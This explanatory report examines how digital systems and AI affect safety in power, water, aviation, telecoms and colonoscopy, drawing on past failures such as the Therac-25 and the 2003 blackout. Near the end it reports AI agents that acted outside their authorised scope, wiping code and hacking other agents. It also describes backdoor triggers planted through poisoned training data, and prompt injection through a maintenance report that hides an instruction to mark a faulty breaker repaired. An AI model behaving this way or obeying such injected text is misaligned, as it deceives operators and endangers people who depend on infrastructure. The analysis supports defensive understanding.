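AI's role in colonoscopy is closer to the advisory one that utilities have in mind, because a doctor still makes every decision. Doctors look for and remove adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer over five to ten years, but they miss some. The AI analyses the camera's video and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth. Researchers usually measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

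AI for colorectal cancer screening, unlike driverless taxis, has been tested in randomized trials. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a meta-analysis of 28 trials with 23,861 patients. AI raised the detection rate by 20% in relative terms and cut the share of missed adenomas by 55%. The trials measured doctors and software together, so if doctors looked less carefully because they trusted the software, the results already include any harm this caused while it was on. In the alarm example, the equivalent would be measuring unhandled upsets directly instead of guessing *m*, the share of unflagged upsets that operators miss.

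But most of the additional adenomas were very small. The trials found no significant change in the detection of sessile serrated lesions, a flat type of growth. Doctors also removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are hard for the software to distinguish from adenomas. A separate meta-analysis of seven trials found no significant effect on the detection of advanced adenomas, the large or abnormal ones that worry doctors most.

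Results from routine practice vary more:

| | Without AI | With AI | Advanced adenomas, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenzhou, China: 17,604 patients | 27.3% | 29.5% | 5.7% and 5.6% |
| Dongtan, South Korea: 948 matched patients | 26.4% | 35.9% | 2.1% and 3.2% (not significant) |

*Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared patients at the Chinese hospital before and after it installed AI, so any other change over those months could have affected the result. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* (Ham, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared rooms with and without AI in South Korea over the same period, but the doctors knew they were being monitored for the study. Ham and colleagues also cite two meta-analyses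 of routine practice. One found no significant improvement in detection, and the other found a rise from 35.8% to 36.3%.

It also isn't clear which doctors benefit. In Wenzhou, the gain came from experienced doctors and from male doctors. Female doctors there found adenomas in 30.1% of patients without AI, slightly more than male doctors found with it. In South Korea, trainees improved the most, while experienced doctors with low detection rates barely improved.

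Nobody knows whether AI's extra detections prevent cancer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues cite an association in which each additional percentage point of detection goes with a 3% lower risk of cancer after a colonoscopy. If that held for AI, even the modest gain in Wenzhou would be worth having, but it may not hold when most of the extra growths are 5 mm across or smaller. Long-term outcome data are lacking, according to the review, and collecting them would take enormous trials. About one patient in 1,000 develops cancer in each year after a colonoscopy, so we would expect only about 24 cases across all 28 trials in a year of follow-up, too few to detect even a fairly large difference between the two groups.

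### Why better forecasts need not mean fewer accidents

In power, water, rail and nuclear systems, as in colonoscopy, what is easy to measure can come several steps before the harm. A machine-learning tool that finds leaks in a water network sooner saves water, but it makes people safer only if those leaks would have let in contamination or undermined a road, and if crews repair them in time. A tool that predicts pump failures may reduce maintenance costs and hours of lost service, but it improves safety only where a failure would endanger someone.

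Improving a model's average accuracy can even reduce safety. For example, a forecast of electricity demand might be off by 3% on 364 days of the year and by 5% on the coldest day. A new model might cut the error to 2% on ordinary days but be off by 15% on the coldest day. The average error would fall by about a third, from 3.0% to 2.0%, but the grid would be less prepared for the one day when a power shortage could kill people.

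To show that a tool reduces harm, an operator would need to compare the rate of injuries or dangerous events with and without it, for example per operating hour or per kilometre of pipe. That requires knowing where the tool is in use. Given the gaps RAND Europe found in Britain, outsiders would often lack this measure of exposure, as they do with Cruise. Where accidents are too rare to count, an operator could reasonably count unhandled alarms, late shutdowns or trains passing red signals instead, provided that these events do lead to accidents.

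### What the successes have in common

Auto GCAS and the software that marks growths in the bowel each do one task. Driving is a much broader task, but Waymo limited its driverless cars to certain cities and kept them off motorways during the period that Teoh and colleagues studied. In each case the developers could say in advance what a failure would look like.

A safe action was also available. A jet about to hit the ground should pull up, and a car about to hit something should usually brake. Removing a suspicious growth is normally safer than leaving it, although some removals are unnecessary, as with the extra hyperplastic polyps. TCAS also recommends a safe action, but the crew must carry it out.

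Developers could find out quickly and often whether the system was right. The Air Force repeatedly flew its jets at the ground to test its system, and Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a month. When a doctor removes a growth, a laboratory can determine whether it was an adenoma. Developers could also compare results with how people performed without the system, using crashes per flight hour, police reports, or patients whose doctors worked without AI. Real collisions are too rare to make this comparison for TCAS, so engineers had to make it in a simulator.

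Some infrastructure tasks fit this description reasonably well. Spotting a worn railway axle is a narrow task, the safe response is to take the vehicle out of service, and an inspection soon shows whether the warning was correct. Running a power grid through a cascading failure is a poor fit. Disconnecting an overloaded line protects that line but pushes its load onto others, so the operator has no equivalent of pulling up. Such emergencies are also too rare and too varied to provide much of a record of how human operators perform.

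## How have digital systems that safety depended on failed?

Auto GCAS has saved pilots, but other digital systems have killed people by doing something dangerous or by failing to do something people relied on. Seven failures between 1985 and 2026 show how this happens. All involved conventional software, so they are better evidence about the systems AI would join than about AI itself.

### A safeguard moved into software

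The Therac-25 treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. For X-rays, it used an electron beam about a hundred times stronger and fired it at a metal target, which a turntable moved between the beam and the patient. The main danger was that the strong beam would fire without the target in place. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine massively overdosed six people, some of whom died (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*).

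Earlier Therac machines had physical devices and circuits, called interlocks, that stopped the beam from firing if the turntable was in the wrong place. In the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), relied on software for much of this checking.

In March 1986 an operator of a radiation therapy machine at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if the operator finished editing within that time, part of the program missed the change. The screen then showed the right treatment, but the machine delivered the wrong one, an overdose, and stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". The operator was used to harmless stops and pressed the key to proceed, which gave the patient a second overdose. The same fault caused another patient's overdose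 in April before staff worked out how to reproduce it, and both patients died.

The previous model, the Therac-20, had the same software error, but according to *The Therac-25 Incidents* its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. AECL's eventual correction to the Therac-25 included a similar safeguard, a circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and halts the beam after one pulse. Leveson and Turner write that this protects against hardware failures and a wide range of software errors, even if some bugs have not been found.

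Nobody officially investigated the accidents, and Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that only partial information exists about how AECL developed and checked the software. Engineers also now follow the lesson about interlocks somewhat less. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

### An alarm that went quiet

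On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Anderson and Bell (2012), in *Lights Out*, estimated that it caused about 90 deaths in New York City alone. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the blackout to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid.

According to IT World Canada, FirstEnergy's operators relied on a program that gave visual and audible alerts about events on the power system. The program stalled at 2:14 pm, and the operators got no warning that it had. The main server failed at 2:41. A backup server took over with the program still stalled and failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the servers without checking with the operators that the alarms worked.

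Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines touched trees that FirstEnergy had failed to trim, according to EEPower's *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Neighbouring utilities phoned to report trouble, but the operators saw nothing wrong on their screens and discounted the calls. The regional coordinator should have provided a second view of the grid, but its monitoring software was down for much of the afternoon because an analyst had forgotten to turn its automatic updates back on. Shortly before 4:06, another major line tripped. The rest of the collapse took about seven minutes, which was too fast for anyone to stop it.

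The operators could have managed without the alarm program if they had known it was off, for instance by sending staff to substations and taking the phone calls seriously. But they had come to take the absence of alarms as a sign that all was well. NERC, the electricity industry's reliability council, refused in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) to list "the alarm processor failed" as a cause, and blamed the decisions and omissions of people and organizations. The main correction followed that view. The task force recommended mandatory and enforceable reliability standards, according to ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004), and Congress provided for them in 2005.

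### One sensor and one file

Boeing gave the 737 MAX an automatic function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when it appeared to be too high. The aircraft had two vanes on the sides of the fuselage to measure the angle of the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one of them on any flight. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals because it expected crews to recognize a malfunction as a familiar problem with the tail controls and respond within seconds.

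On 29 October 2018, a vane that measures the wing's angle to the oncoming air read about 21 degrees too high on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The false reading triggered MCAS, automatic flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The night before, another crew, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, had saved the same aircraft from the same fault by using two switches that cut power to the tail motor. When MCAS activated on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX in March 2019, the crew also used those switches, but at high speed they could not move the tail by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

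Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack vanes, acts only once each time the angle gets too high, and never pushes the nose down harder than the pilots can counter by pulling back. Auto GCAS had similar limits from the start.

In July 2024 a faulty file in a routine update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike's software runs at the core of Windows. According to the company's own analysis, part of the update called for 21 inputs when the program supplied only 20, and the attempt to read the missing one crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again whenever they restarted, so staff had to repair them one at a time. Hospitals postponed operations, and emergency call centres in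 several American states lost their systems.

Those machines were less than 1% of the world's Windows computers. The harm came from where they were used, and because a hospital's spare computers usually ran the same security software as the ones they were meant to replace. CrowdStrike now checks the number of inputs and releases such updates in stages, so a bad file should reach fewer customers before someone notices.

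### An airliner that recovered

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the drop after four or five seconds, according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial archive of American investigation records, lists 22 people with minor injuries.

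JetBlue identified one of the A320's two elevator and aileron computers as faulty. These computers move the control surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. They back each other up, and AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) describes five more computers that work alongside them. But backups that share software can share its flaws. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reproduces a notice in which Airbus told airlines that a particular software version left the computer vulnerable to solar flares. In the worst case, an uncommanded movement could overstress the airframe.

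Airbus asked airlines to fix around 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025). Regulators required the fix before each aircraft's next passenger flight. EASA says a software update had introduced the weakness, so the simplest fix was to return to an earlier version. The cause of the dive is less certain. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, still describes the malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor".

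### Two outages of emergency calls

Australians reach the emergency services by dialling 000. In September 2025, engineers from Nokia were upgrading 18 firewalls, which filter network traffic, for the phone company Optus. The first 15 upgrades went well. For the 16th, the engineer had doubts about the procedure and isolated the firewall as a precaution, but nobody had diverted its traffic. The network automatically rerouted ordinary calls but not emergency calls, and about three-quarters of emergency calls in the affected regions failed over almost 14 hours, according to the review that Optus commissioned from Kerry Schott. More than 450 emergency calls failed, and Information Age's *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* (2026) reports that the outage has been linked to two deaths.

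Nokia and Optus both received alerts. Nokia's engineers thought theirs was a side effect of the upgrade. Optus's engineers asked Nokia about it but took no further action. Optus also tracked emergency calls as a national total, which hid the drop in particular regions.

A phone that cannot place an emergency call on its own network is supposed to switch to another. Phones on only 66 of the 605 numbers involved did so, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. Switching could take 40 to 60 seconds, during which the caller heard nothing, and Schott thought people in an emergency were unlikely to wait that long. Optus had also cut how long its network kept trying to connect an emergency call, from 600 seconds to 10. The change was meant to help one model of Google phone retry after a failed emergency call, but it may have weakened the fallback to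 other networks. Other networks use settings of 150 to 600 seconds, according to iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on*, and Optus has since gone back to 600.

Schott blamed the mistakes on "a lack of care" and poor adherence to procedure. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) objects that the engineer correctly followed a procedure that three reviewers had approved, and that Schott never found out why Nokia had chosen that procedure. The objection goes slightly too far, since some engineers did skip the meetings meant to assess the work. But telling staff to follow procedures would not have helped, because the approved procedure lacked the essential step.

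According to the *Opening Statement* (2025) of DITRDCSA, the government department responsible for communications, amendments made in April 2025 strengthened the duty to let other networks carry emergency calls during an outage. The amendments took effect on 1 November, six weeks after this outage.

In July 2026, Telstra, Australia's largest phone company, had an outage that began in its timekeeping system, which few people would associate with safety. Telstra's mobile network took the date and time from servers in Melbourne, Sydney and Perth, which in turn took them from more authoritative servers. Until 2020, each of the three could use two of these sources, but new equipment then left the Melbourne server with only one, in Sydney (Hochstein, *Thoughts on the July 8th Telestra outage report*, 2026). *Telstra sowed seeds for its July mobile outage in 2020* (iTnews, 2026) adds that engineers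 changed the settings so that servers could follow whichever source seemed most stable and accurate.

In October 2025 Telstra's Melbourne server began losing contact with Sydney, so engineers let it take the time from a GPS card. GPS counts weeks with a 10-bit number, which returns to zero after 1,024 weeks, or just under 20 years. The card needed a software update to handle the reset, but Telstra had decided against the update because nothing used the card at the time. iTnews' *Telstra broke its network with undocumented time fix* reports that nobody recorded the engineers' change.

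On 8 July, technicians replaced Telstra's Melbourne unit to fix its power supply. When it came back at 2:50 am, the card had reset and began sending a date from 2006 into the network, according to Technology Audit Partners' *TAP Findings for Telstra Outage*. Other servers accepted the date, and calls failed across the country. TelSoc notes that the systems downstream accepted the wrong date because it looked plausible. Telstra had three servers in three cities, which would have protected it if a building had burned down, but not against an error that the servers could pass to one another.

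After emergency calls failed during its July outage, Telstra made 639 welfare checks and found seven people who needed help. IBTimes UK's *Telstra Outage Update* reports that passenger and freight trains also stopped because the national track operator used Telstra's 4G network to talk to drivers. Telstra's chief executive admitted that the company had not treated timing as a critical capability, according to CNA's *Telstra CEO says external review finds network timing system caused July outage*. Telstra has since added alarms for its time servers and tightened its laboratory testing.

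### Why so little of this was wear

Broken hardware played a small part in these failures:

| Failure | Faulty hardware | What the design got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | None in the Tyler accidents | Nothing outside the software blocked the strong beam |
| 2003 blackout | None in the alarm system | The backup server copied the fault of the main one |
| 737 MAX | One vane | One reading was enough to push the nose down repeatedly |
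| CrowdStrike | None | Computers that should have replaced each other shared one update |
| Airbus A320 | Possibly data corrupted by radiation | An update made the computer more vulnerable |
| Optus | None | Isolating the firewall had different effects on ordinary and emergency calls |
| Telstra | A power supply, whose repair set off the outage | Servers in different cities could follow the same wrong date |

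In some of these failures, most clearly MCAS, the designers set the wrong requirements and the software met them. At Optus, procedures and settings that each seemed reasonable interacted badly. In each of the blackout, CrowdStrike and Telstra cases, equipment that people had assumed was independent failed from a common cause.

Leveson and Turner say that most computer-related accidents come from errors in requirements, such as conditions nobody thought to include, and they regard the Therac-25 as unusual because it involved coding errors. CrowdStrike's file and FirstEnergy's alarm program also involved coding errors. But in all three cases, the errors did as much harm as they did because nobody had required safeguards to contain them.

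Calculations like the 61508 Association's, which count only random hardware failures, would have predicted almost none of these failures. Hardware does still break, though. Optus lost voice calls in parts of four states and territories for 76 minutes in September 2026, and iTnews' *Optus outage attributed to hardware failure at exchange* reports that a hardware failure was the cause.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

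The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however hard people try to prevent them. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 prompted the book. Perrow sorted systems by their complexity and coupling. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly, with little slack and few chances to stop or improvise. Complexity lets small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling lets the combined failure spread before anyone understands it.

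Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices can increase the risk because they add parts that can interact. Better management has limits too, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power because an accident could be catastrophic and other sources of energy exist.

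The blackout fits this account well, and so does the Telstra failure, in which repairing a power supply stopped trains. The shortened timer at Optus is a good example of a safety measure with a harmful side effect.

Nancy Leveson, the engineer who investigated the Therac-25, is more hopeful in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She treats an accident as a failure to enforce a constraint, such as "the strong beam must never fire without the target in place". Software, operators, managers and regulators all help to enforce constraints, and an accident can happen when one of them acts on a wrong picture of what is going on. FirstEnergy's operators, for example, were working from a picture of the grid that had stopped updating.

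Engineers can use this idea before they build anything. They list each control action and ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, take it, take it too early or late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. For MCAS, they would have had to ask what happens if it pushes the nose down when the nose is not too high, and what could cause that. The method can find this hazard even if every component works as specified.

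Leveson agrees with Perrow that backup components have limits but thinks he underrates engineers' other tools, such as simplifying a system, adding slack, or blocking a hazard directly, as AECL's circuit did. Airliners are complex and tightly coupled, yet flying has become extremely safe.

The corrections partly support Leveson, because most were simple and available in advance. Boeing could have compared the two vanes from the beginning. But even if each accident was avoidable, engineers might not have been able to avoid all of them. Before the outage, the GPS update was one of many that Telstra might have installed, and the reason for leaving it out was sound until somebody started using the card. Perrow's claim is also hard to test because he gives no rate at which normal accidents should occur.

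Perrow and Leveson would probably judge an AI addition differently. Perrow would see an AI system that monitors a plant as one more part that can interact with the rest. Leveson would ask which constraints the AI could violate and what would enforce them if it did. A circuit that cuts off the beam works whether a programmer or a machine-learning system produced the faulty software.

### The accidents nobody investigates

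Seven failures can show how digital systems go wrong, but not how often they do or whether software does more harm than good. Suppose an industry would have 100 accidents in a decade without software, and that software prevents 90 of them but causes five new ones. Investigators would then report on 15 accidents, a third of them caused by software. The 90 prevented accidents would leave hardly any record, so a reader of the reports might conclude that the industry would be safer without software.

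The Therac-20 shows how easily a prevented accident can go unnoticed. At a radiation centre in Chicago, the machine's fuses blew and its circuit breakers tripped whenever new students practised on it. The students edited the settings in unusual ways, which triggered the same error that later killed patients in Tyler, Texas. The interlocks stopped the beam each time, so for years the staff considered the problem only a nuisance. A physicist at the centre made the connection after the Tyler accidents.

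The record also omits dangerous faults that happened to do no harm. After the 2020 changes, the Melbourne time server behaved oddly whenever it lost contact with Sydney, and Telstra's staff noticed but never opened a ticket to investigate. Aviation handles such faults better. In the A320 incident, nobody died and the aircraft lost only 100 feet of altitude, yet within a month regulators on both sides of the Atlantic had ordered airlines to replace or modify the suspect computers.

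## What new ways of failing does AI add?

The failures from the Therac-25 to Telstra all involved conventional software. Apart from driverless cars, confirmed cases of AI causing a serious infrastructure failure are hard to find. The argument that AI adds new dangers therefore rests mostly on how models behave in other settings and on reasoning about industrial plants, with few accidents to check it against.

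### Suspicions and forecasts

On 13 November 2026 the FAA stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours because radar and radio data had become unreliable. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* reports that the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, said the next day that investigators had "zero evidence of anything AI-related". AI had been an obvious suspect because the agency had extended a cloud-based AI tool for planning flight schedules to all 22 of its en-route regions three days before the stoppage, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *The FAA Grounded Every US Flight Days After Expanding an AI Tool* (2026).

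Bedford later told Congress that the trouble began with a router in Arkansas. The technician installing it did not know that the main fibre-optic line had a defect, and continued despite configuration problems. This sent a flood of traffic down a backup copper line, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide*. *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026) puts the flood at 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The contractor, L3Harris, blames incompatible routers instead, and the transportation secretary has asked for an independent investigation, but neither account involves AI. A worldwide Microsoft outage began the day before. Microsoft's preliminary report attributes the outage to a software defect introduced in July, and the company says AI agents were not involved.

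The small number of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring. Crichton and colleagues found little AI in operational technology in 2024, so it may not have had many chances to fail there. Some failures may also have gone unrecognized. Lee (2026) says in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that too many operators cannot work out what happened after an incident because they collect so little data from their industrial networks. Lee runs Dragos, which sells monitoring for those networks and so stands to gain from this claim. If the claim is right, an AI fault could easily be recorded as an unexplained shutdown.

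Forecasts are easier to find than incidents. Gartner's *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026) predicts such a shutdown by 2028. The consultancy's announcement gives neither a probability nor a method. It also doesn't define a national shutdown, so people may disagree in 2028 about whether the prediction came true. In its hypothetical example, a model mistakes ordinary demand for instability and cuts off power to whole regions. The causes it names, such as a flawed update script or a misplaced decimal, can also bring down systems that contain no AI. Gartner argues that AI is different because even developers cannot always predict what a small change in a model's settings will do.

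### Wrong answers that look normal

Suppose a waterworks uses a model trained on ten years of river readings to set the dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes dirt clump together so that filters can catch it. Then ash from a wildfire upstream washes into the river. The cloudiness, acidity and temperature may each stay within the range of earlier years, so checking each sensor separately reveals no problem, but the combination is new. The model still gives a dose, and nothing about the number shows that the conditions are unfamiliar.

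A fixed formula could also get the dose wrong, but an engineer who knows that the formula uses only cloudiness can guess that ash will cause an error. It is much harder to guess how a model with dozens of inputs will respond. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that in truly novel conditions an AI system may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically, but they do not measure how often this happens.

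More data on safety-related edge cases would help, but CISA notes that these are difficult to capture in industrial settings. Operators also try to keep plants out of dangerous states, so a well-run plant has few examples from which a model could learn to recognize them.

Model drift produces the same kind of error after a change in the plant. For example, a model might monitor a pump's vibration for signs of a failing bearing. The original pump vibrates at 4 mm per second when healthy and at 7 when a bearing is failing. The plant then replaces it with a smoother pump that vibrates at 2 when healthy and at 4 when a bearing is failing. The model is still fitted to the old pump, so it classifies a reading of 4 as healthy and raises no alarm.

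Routine tests can find a seized valve, but drift in a detector of rare faults is much harder to spot. If a plant has two real faults a year and the detector goes from catching 90% of them to catching 70%, the operator should expect three misses in five years instead of one. But a detector that still caught 90% would miss three or more of the ten faults in that period about one time in 14, so the operator could not be sure from five years of records whether the detector had deteriorated.

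Language models can produce false statements in fluent prose. California's grid operator planned to pilot Genie, software that reads outage reports and summarizes them for engineers, who otherwise search hundreds of reports for key words, according to Hindustan Times' *One US state is using AI to fight power cuts*. Nobody has reported a failure. But if a summary said that a power line would be back by 2 pm when the report said 2 am the next day, an engineer might plan to send electricity down a line that was still out of service. An omission would be harder to catch than an error, because the engineer would notice it only by reading the original reports, which is the work the tool is meant to save. CISA's guidance says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology.

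### Slower diagnosis and recovery

When conventional control software stops a pump, its log usually records the reason, such as low pressure at the inlet. The engineer checks the pressure with another gauge, then fixes the supply or replaces the faulty sensor. If a machine-learning controller stops the pump, the log may contain 60 readings and a command to stop, but no reason. The engineer has to work out whether something is wrong with the pump, the data or the model before it is safe to restart, and if the pump fills a town's water tower, the tower drains in the meantime.

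HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* describes this three-way uncertainty but gives no data on how long it lasts. CISA lists longer recovery times as one effect of using AI that people cannot explain. Engineers are developing tools to explain models' outputs, but CISA considers it an open question whether these tools will be good enough for industrial control.

AI failures can also take longer to fix. CrowdStrike traced its crash to one missing input and could add a check for it. But a trained model's wrong output may not come from a faulty line of code. The developer may need to collect new examples, retrain the model, and test it again in case retraining has made it worse at something else.

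Conventional software can be baffling too, as FirstEnergy's operators found in 2003, but an engineer with enough time can normally trace what the software did. More time may not help much with a large model.

### Why an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms

A detector that catches 99% of faults (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of healthy readings (its false-positive rate) will still raise mostly false alarms if only one reading in 10,000 comes from a real fault. A million readings would include 100 faults, and the detector would catch 99 of them. It would also flag 1% of the 999,900 healthy readings, producing 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, would be true.

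In general, with sensitivity *s*, false-positive rate *f* and a share *p* of readings that come from faults:

share of alarms that are true = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

When faults are rare, the result depends mainly on how *f* compares with *p*. Here healthy readings produce false alarms a hundred times as often as faults occur. Better sensitivity would hardly help:

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | True alarms per million readings | False alarms per million readings | Share of alarms that are true |
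|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |

At one reading a minute, the first detector would give about 14 false alarms a day and one true alarm a week. A vendor could still truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate, although a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate.

One remedy for false alarms is to wait for two alarms in a row. If errors in successive readings were independent, this would cut the false-positive rate to 0.01% and lower the sensitivity only to 98%. But the errors often aren't independent, because a dirty sensor that causes an error at noon will probably still be dirty a minute later.

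The arithmetic applies to any detector, including a simple threshold. It matters more for AI because operators want to use it to detect faint signs of rare faults across thousands of signals, where *p* is smallest. AI sold to reduce alarm floods could therefore add to them. CISA warns that false alarms can distract operators and tells them to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true ones.

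The burden of a false alarm depends on how quickly someone can check it. A doctor can dismiss a mistaken box on a colonoscopy screen after a brief look, but a water company may have to send a crew to check a mistaken warning about a remote pumping station.

### Actions that outrun the operator

An AI system that controls equipment can make a problem worse before operators know about it, whereas one that only gives advice can do no harm until somebody acts on the advice. This is why CISA urges caution about letting AI act on a process directly.

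The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how quickly a power grid can fail. Spain lost 15 gigawatts, about 60% of its supply, within five seconds, according to The Independent's *Spain reveals cause of blackout that cancelled flights and left 80,000 stranded*. The voltage had been too high, and power stations disconnected automatically. Perepechko's *Large-scale blackout in Spain in April* reports that some did so without sufficient reason, which added to the chain reaction. The Spanish government blamed technical and planning errors, and neither source mentions AI.

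AI controllers could cause a similar chain reaction. Lee says that some companies are exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Suppose a hundred battery sites are charging, and their controllers have all learned to disconnect when the voltage rises. Charging batteries absorb surplus power, so each disconnection pushes the voltage higher and makes the next more likely. The combined disconnections could bring down the grid, even though each controller is protecting its own site. Fixed-rule controllers can also cause this, but engineers can read their thresholds and simulate the result in advance.

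An agent can also take an action that nobody anticipated. In several cases in 2026, AI agents acted outside their authorised scope. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) lists agents that leaked sensitive information, wiped companies' code and hacked other agents. Jackson argues that agents act fast and unpredictably in systems that are already complex and tightly coupled. Applying Perrow's theory, Jackson concludes that we should assume "normal" AI accidents are inevitable, though this is as hard to test as Perrow's own conclusion.

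Speed can also be a reason to use automation. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation for balancing a grid within milliseconds, if there are safeguards, because people are too slow to do it. The danger of escalation therefore counts most against AI in jobs where a person would have time to step in.

### When many operators share a supplier

Suppose 20 utilities each use a different model, and each model has a 1% chance a year of a serious failure. If they all switch to one equally reliable model, the expected number of failures stays at 0.2 a year. But there is now a 1% chance each year that all 20 utilities fail together, which was practically impossible before.

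It is worse for utilities to fail in the same way at the same time, because they rely on one another to notice problems. In 2003, neighbouring utilities phoned FirstEnergy about trouble that its own screens did not show. If all of them had used an AI model with the same blind spot, perhaps none would have noticed the trouble and called.

Updates can spread a defect in the same way, as CrowdStrike's did. People notice a crash within minutes, but a new version of a model might run without crashing at every utility and still be worse at recognizing one rare kind of fault. Each utility would see too few of those faults to notice the decline.

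Buying from two AI suppliers may not prevent an outage if both depend on the same infrastructure. Insider.gr's *Έπεσαν ChatGTP, Grok, Claude και Gemini* describes an outage in which reports of trouble with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini, the chatbots of four rival companies, all jumped in the same minute. Cursor, a programming tool built on models from two of those companies, also failed. The article's guess is that shared cloud services or internet routing caused the outage.

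A supplier could also go out of business. Lee expects a downturn in the AI market at some point and asks operators what they would do if an AI product disappeared overnight. Even if that forecast is wrong, a supplier could withdraw a product or lose its data centre. CISA says some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. An operator may therefore depend on a supplier in this way without having chosen to.

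### AI that needs the grid it helps to run

The Iberian blackout also disrupted mobile networks and internet connections, and power was not fully back until early the next day. A grid operator whose AI tool ran in a distant data centre could have lost access to the tool just as restoration began. Backup generators at the data centre would not have helped if the connection to the control room was down.

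The dependence can then prolong the outage. Without the tool, engineers take longer to decide which lines to reconnect first. Meanwhile, the batteries in mobile masts run down, so repair crews lose contact with the control room, which slows the restoration further. Sharma and Pursiainen note that electricity and communications often act as hubs through which failures spread to other services.

None of this makes the grid less safe than it was before AI, as long as the engineers can still restore power without the tool. The loop becomes dangerous once they reorganize their work around the tool.

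### Attackers

Adding AI can give attackers new ways to get into a plant's systems. A model needs data from the plant, and if it runs in the cloud or its vendor maintains it remotely, the plant may need a new connection between its control network and the outside world.

Attackers can also target the model itself. They may be able to plant a hidden trigger by tampering with its training data, so that the model works normally until a particular input appears. If it is a language model, they can hide instructions in a document it will read, which is called prompt injection. For example, a contractor's maintenance report might contain a hidden instruction to list a faulty breaker as repaired. Ordinary control software has no equivalent weakness because it takes commands only in fixed formats.

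AI also helps people who attack conventional systems. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks. Three of the ten produced workable plans in roughly 90% of attempts. Frenos did not name the models, and planning an attack is much easier than carrying one out. An operator faces this threat whether or not it adopts AI, so it is not a reason to leave AI out. It could even be a reason to add AI, if AI helps defenders more than the new connections help attackers.

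Software patches may also expose operators who avoid AI to its effects. Researchers now use AI to find security flaws much faster, and suppliers have to fix them. In October 2026, banks, airlines and telecommunications companies rushed to fix flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP, a language used to build websites, according to IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?*. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, a Reuters article published by The Business Times, reports that Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws in one month that autumn, nearly 20 times as many as in the same month a year earlier. Security specialists told Reuters that companies often install emergency patches without full testing, and that this probably contributed to the November outages.

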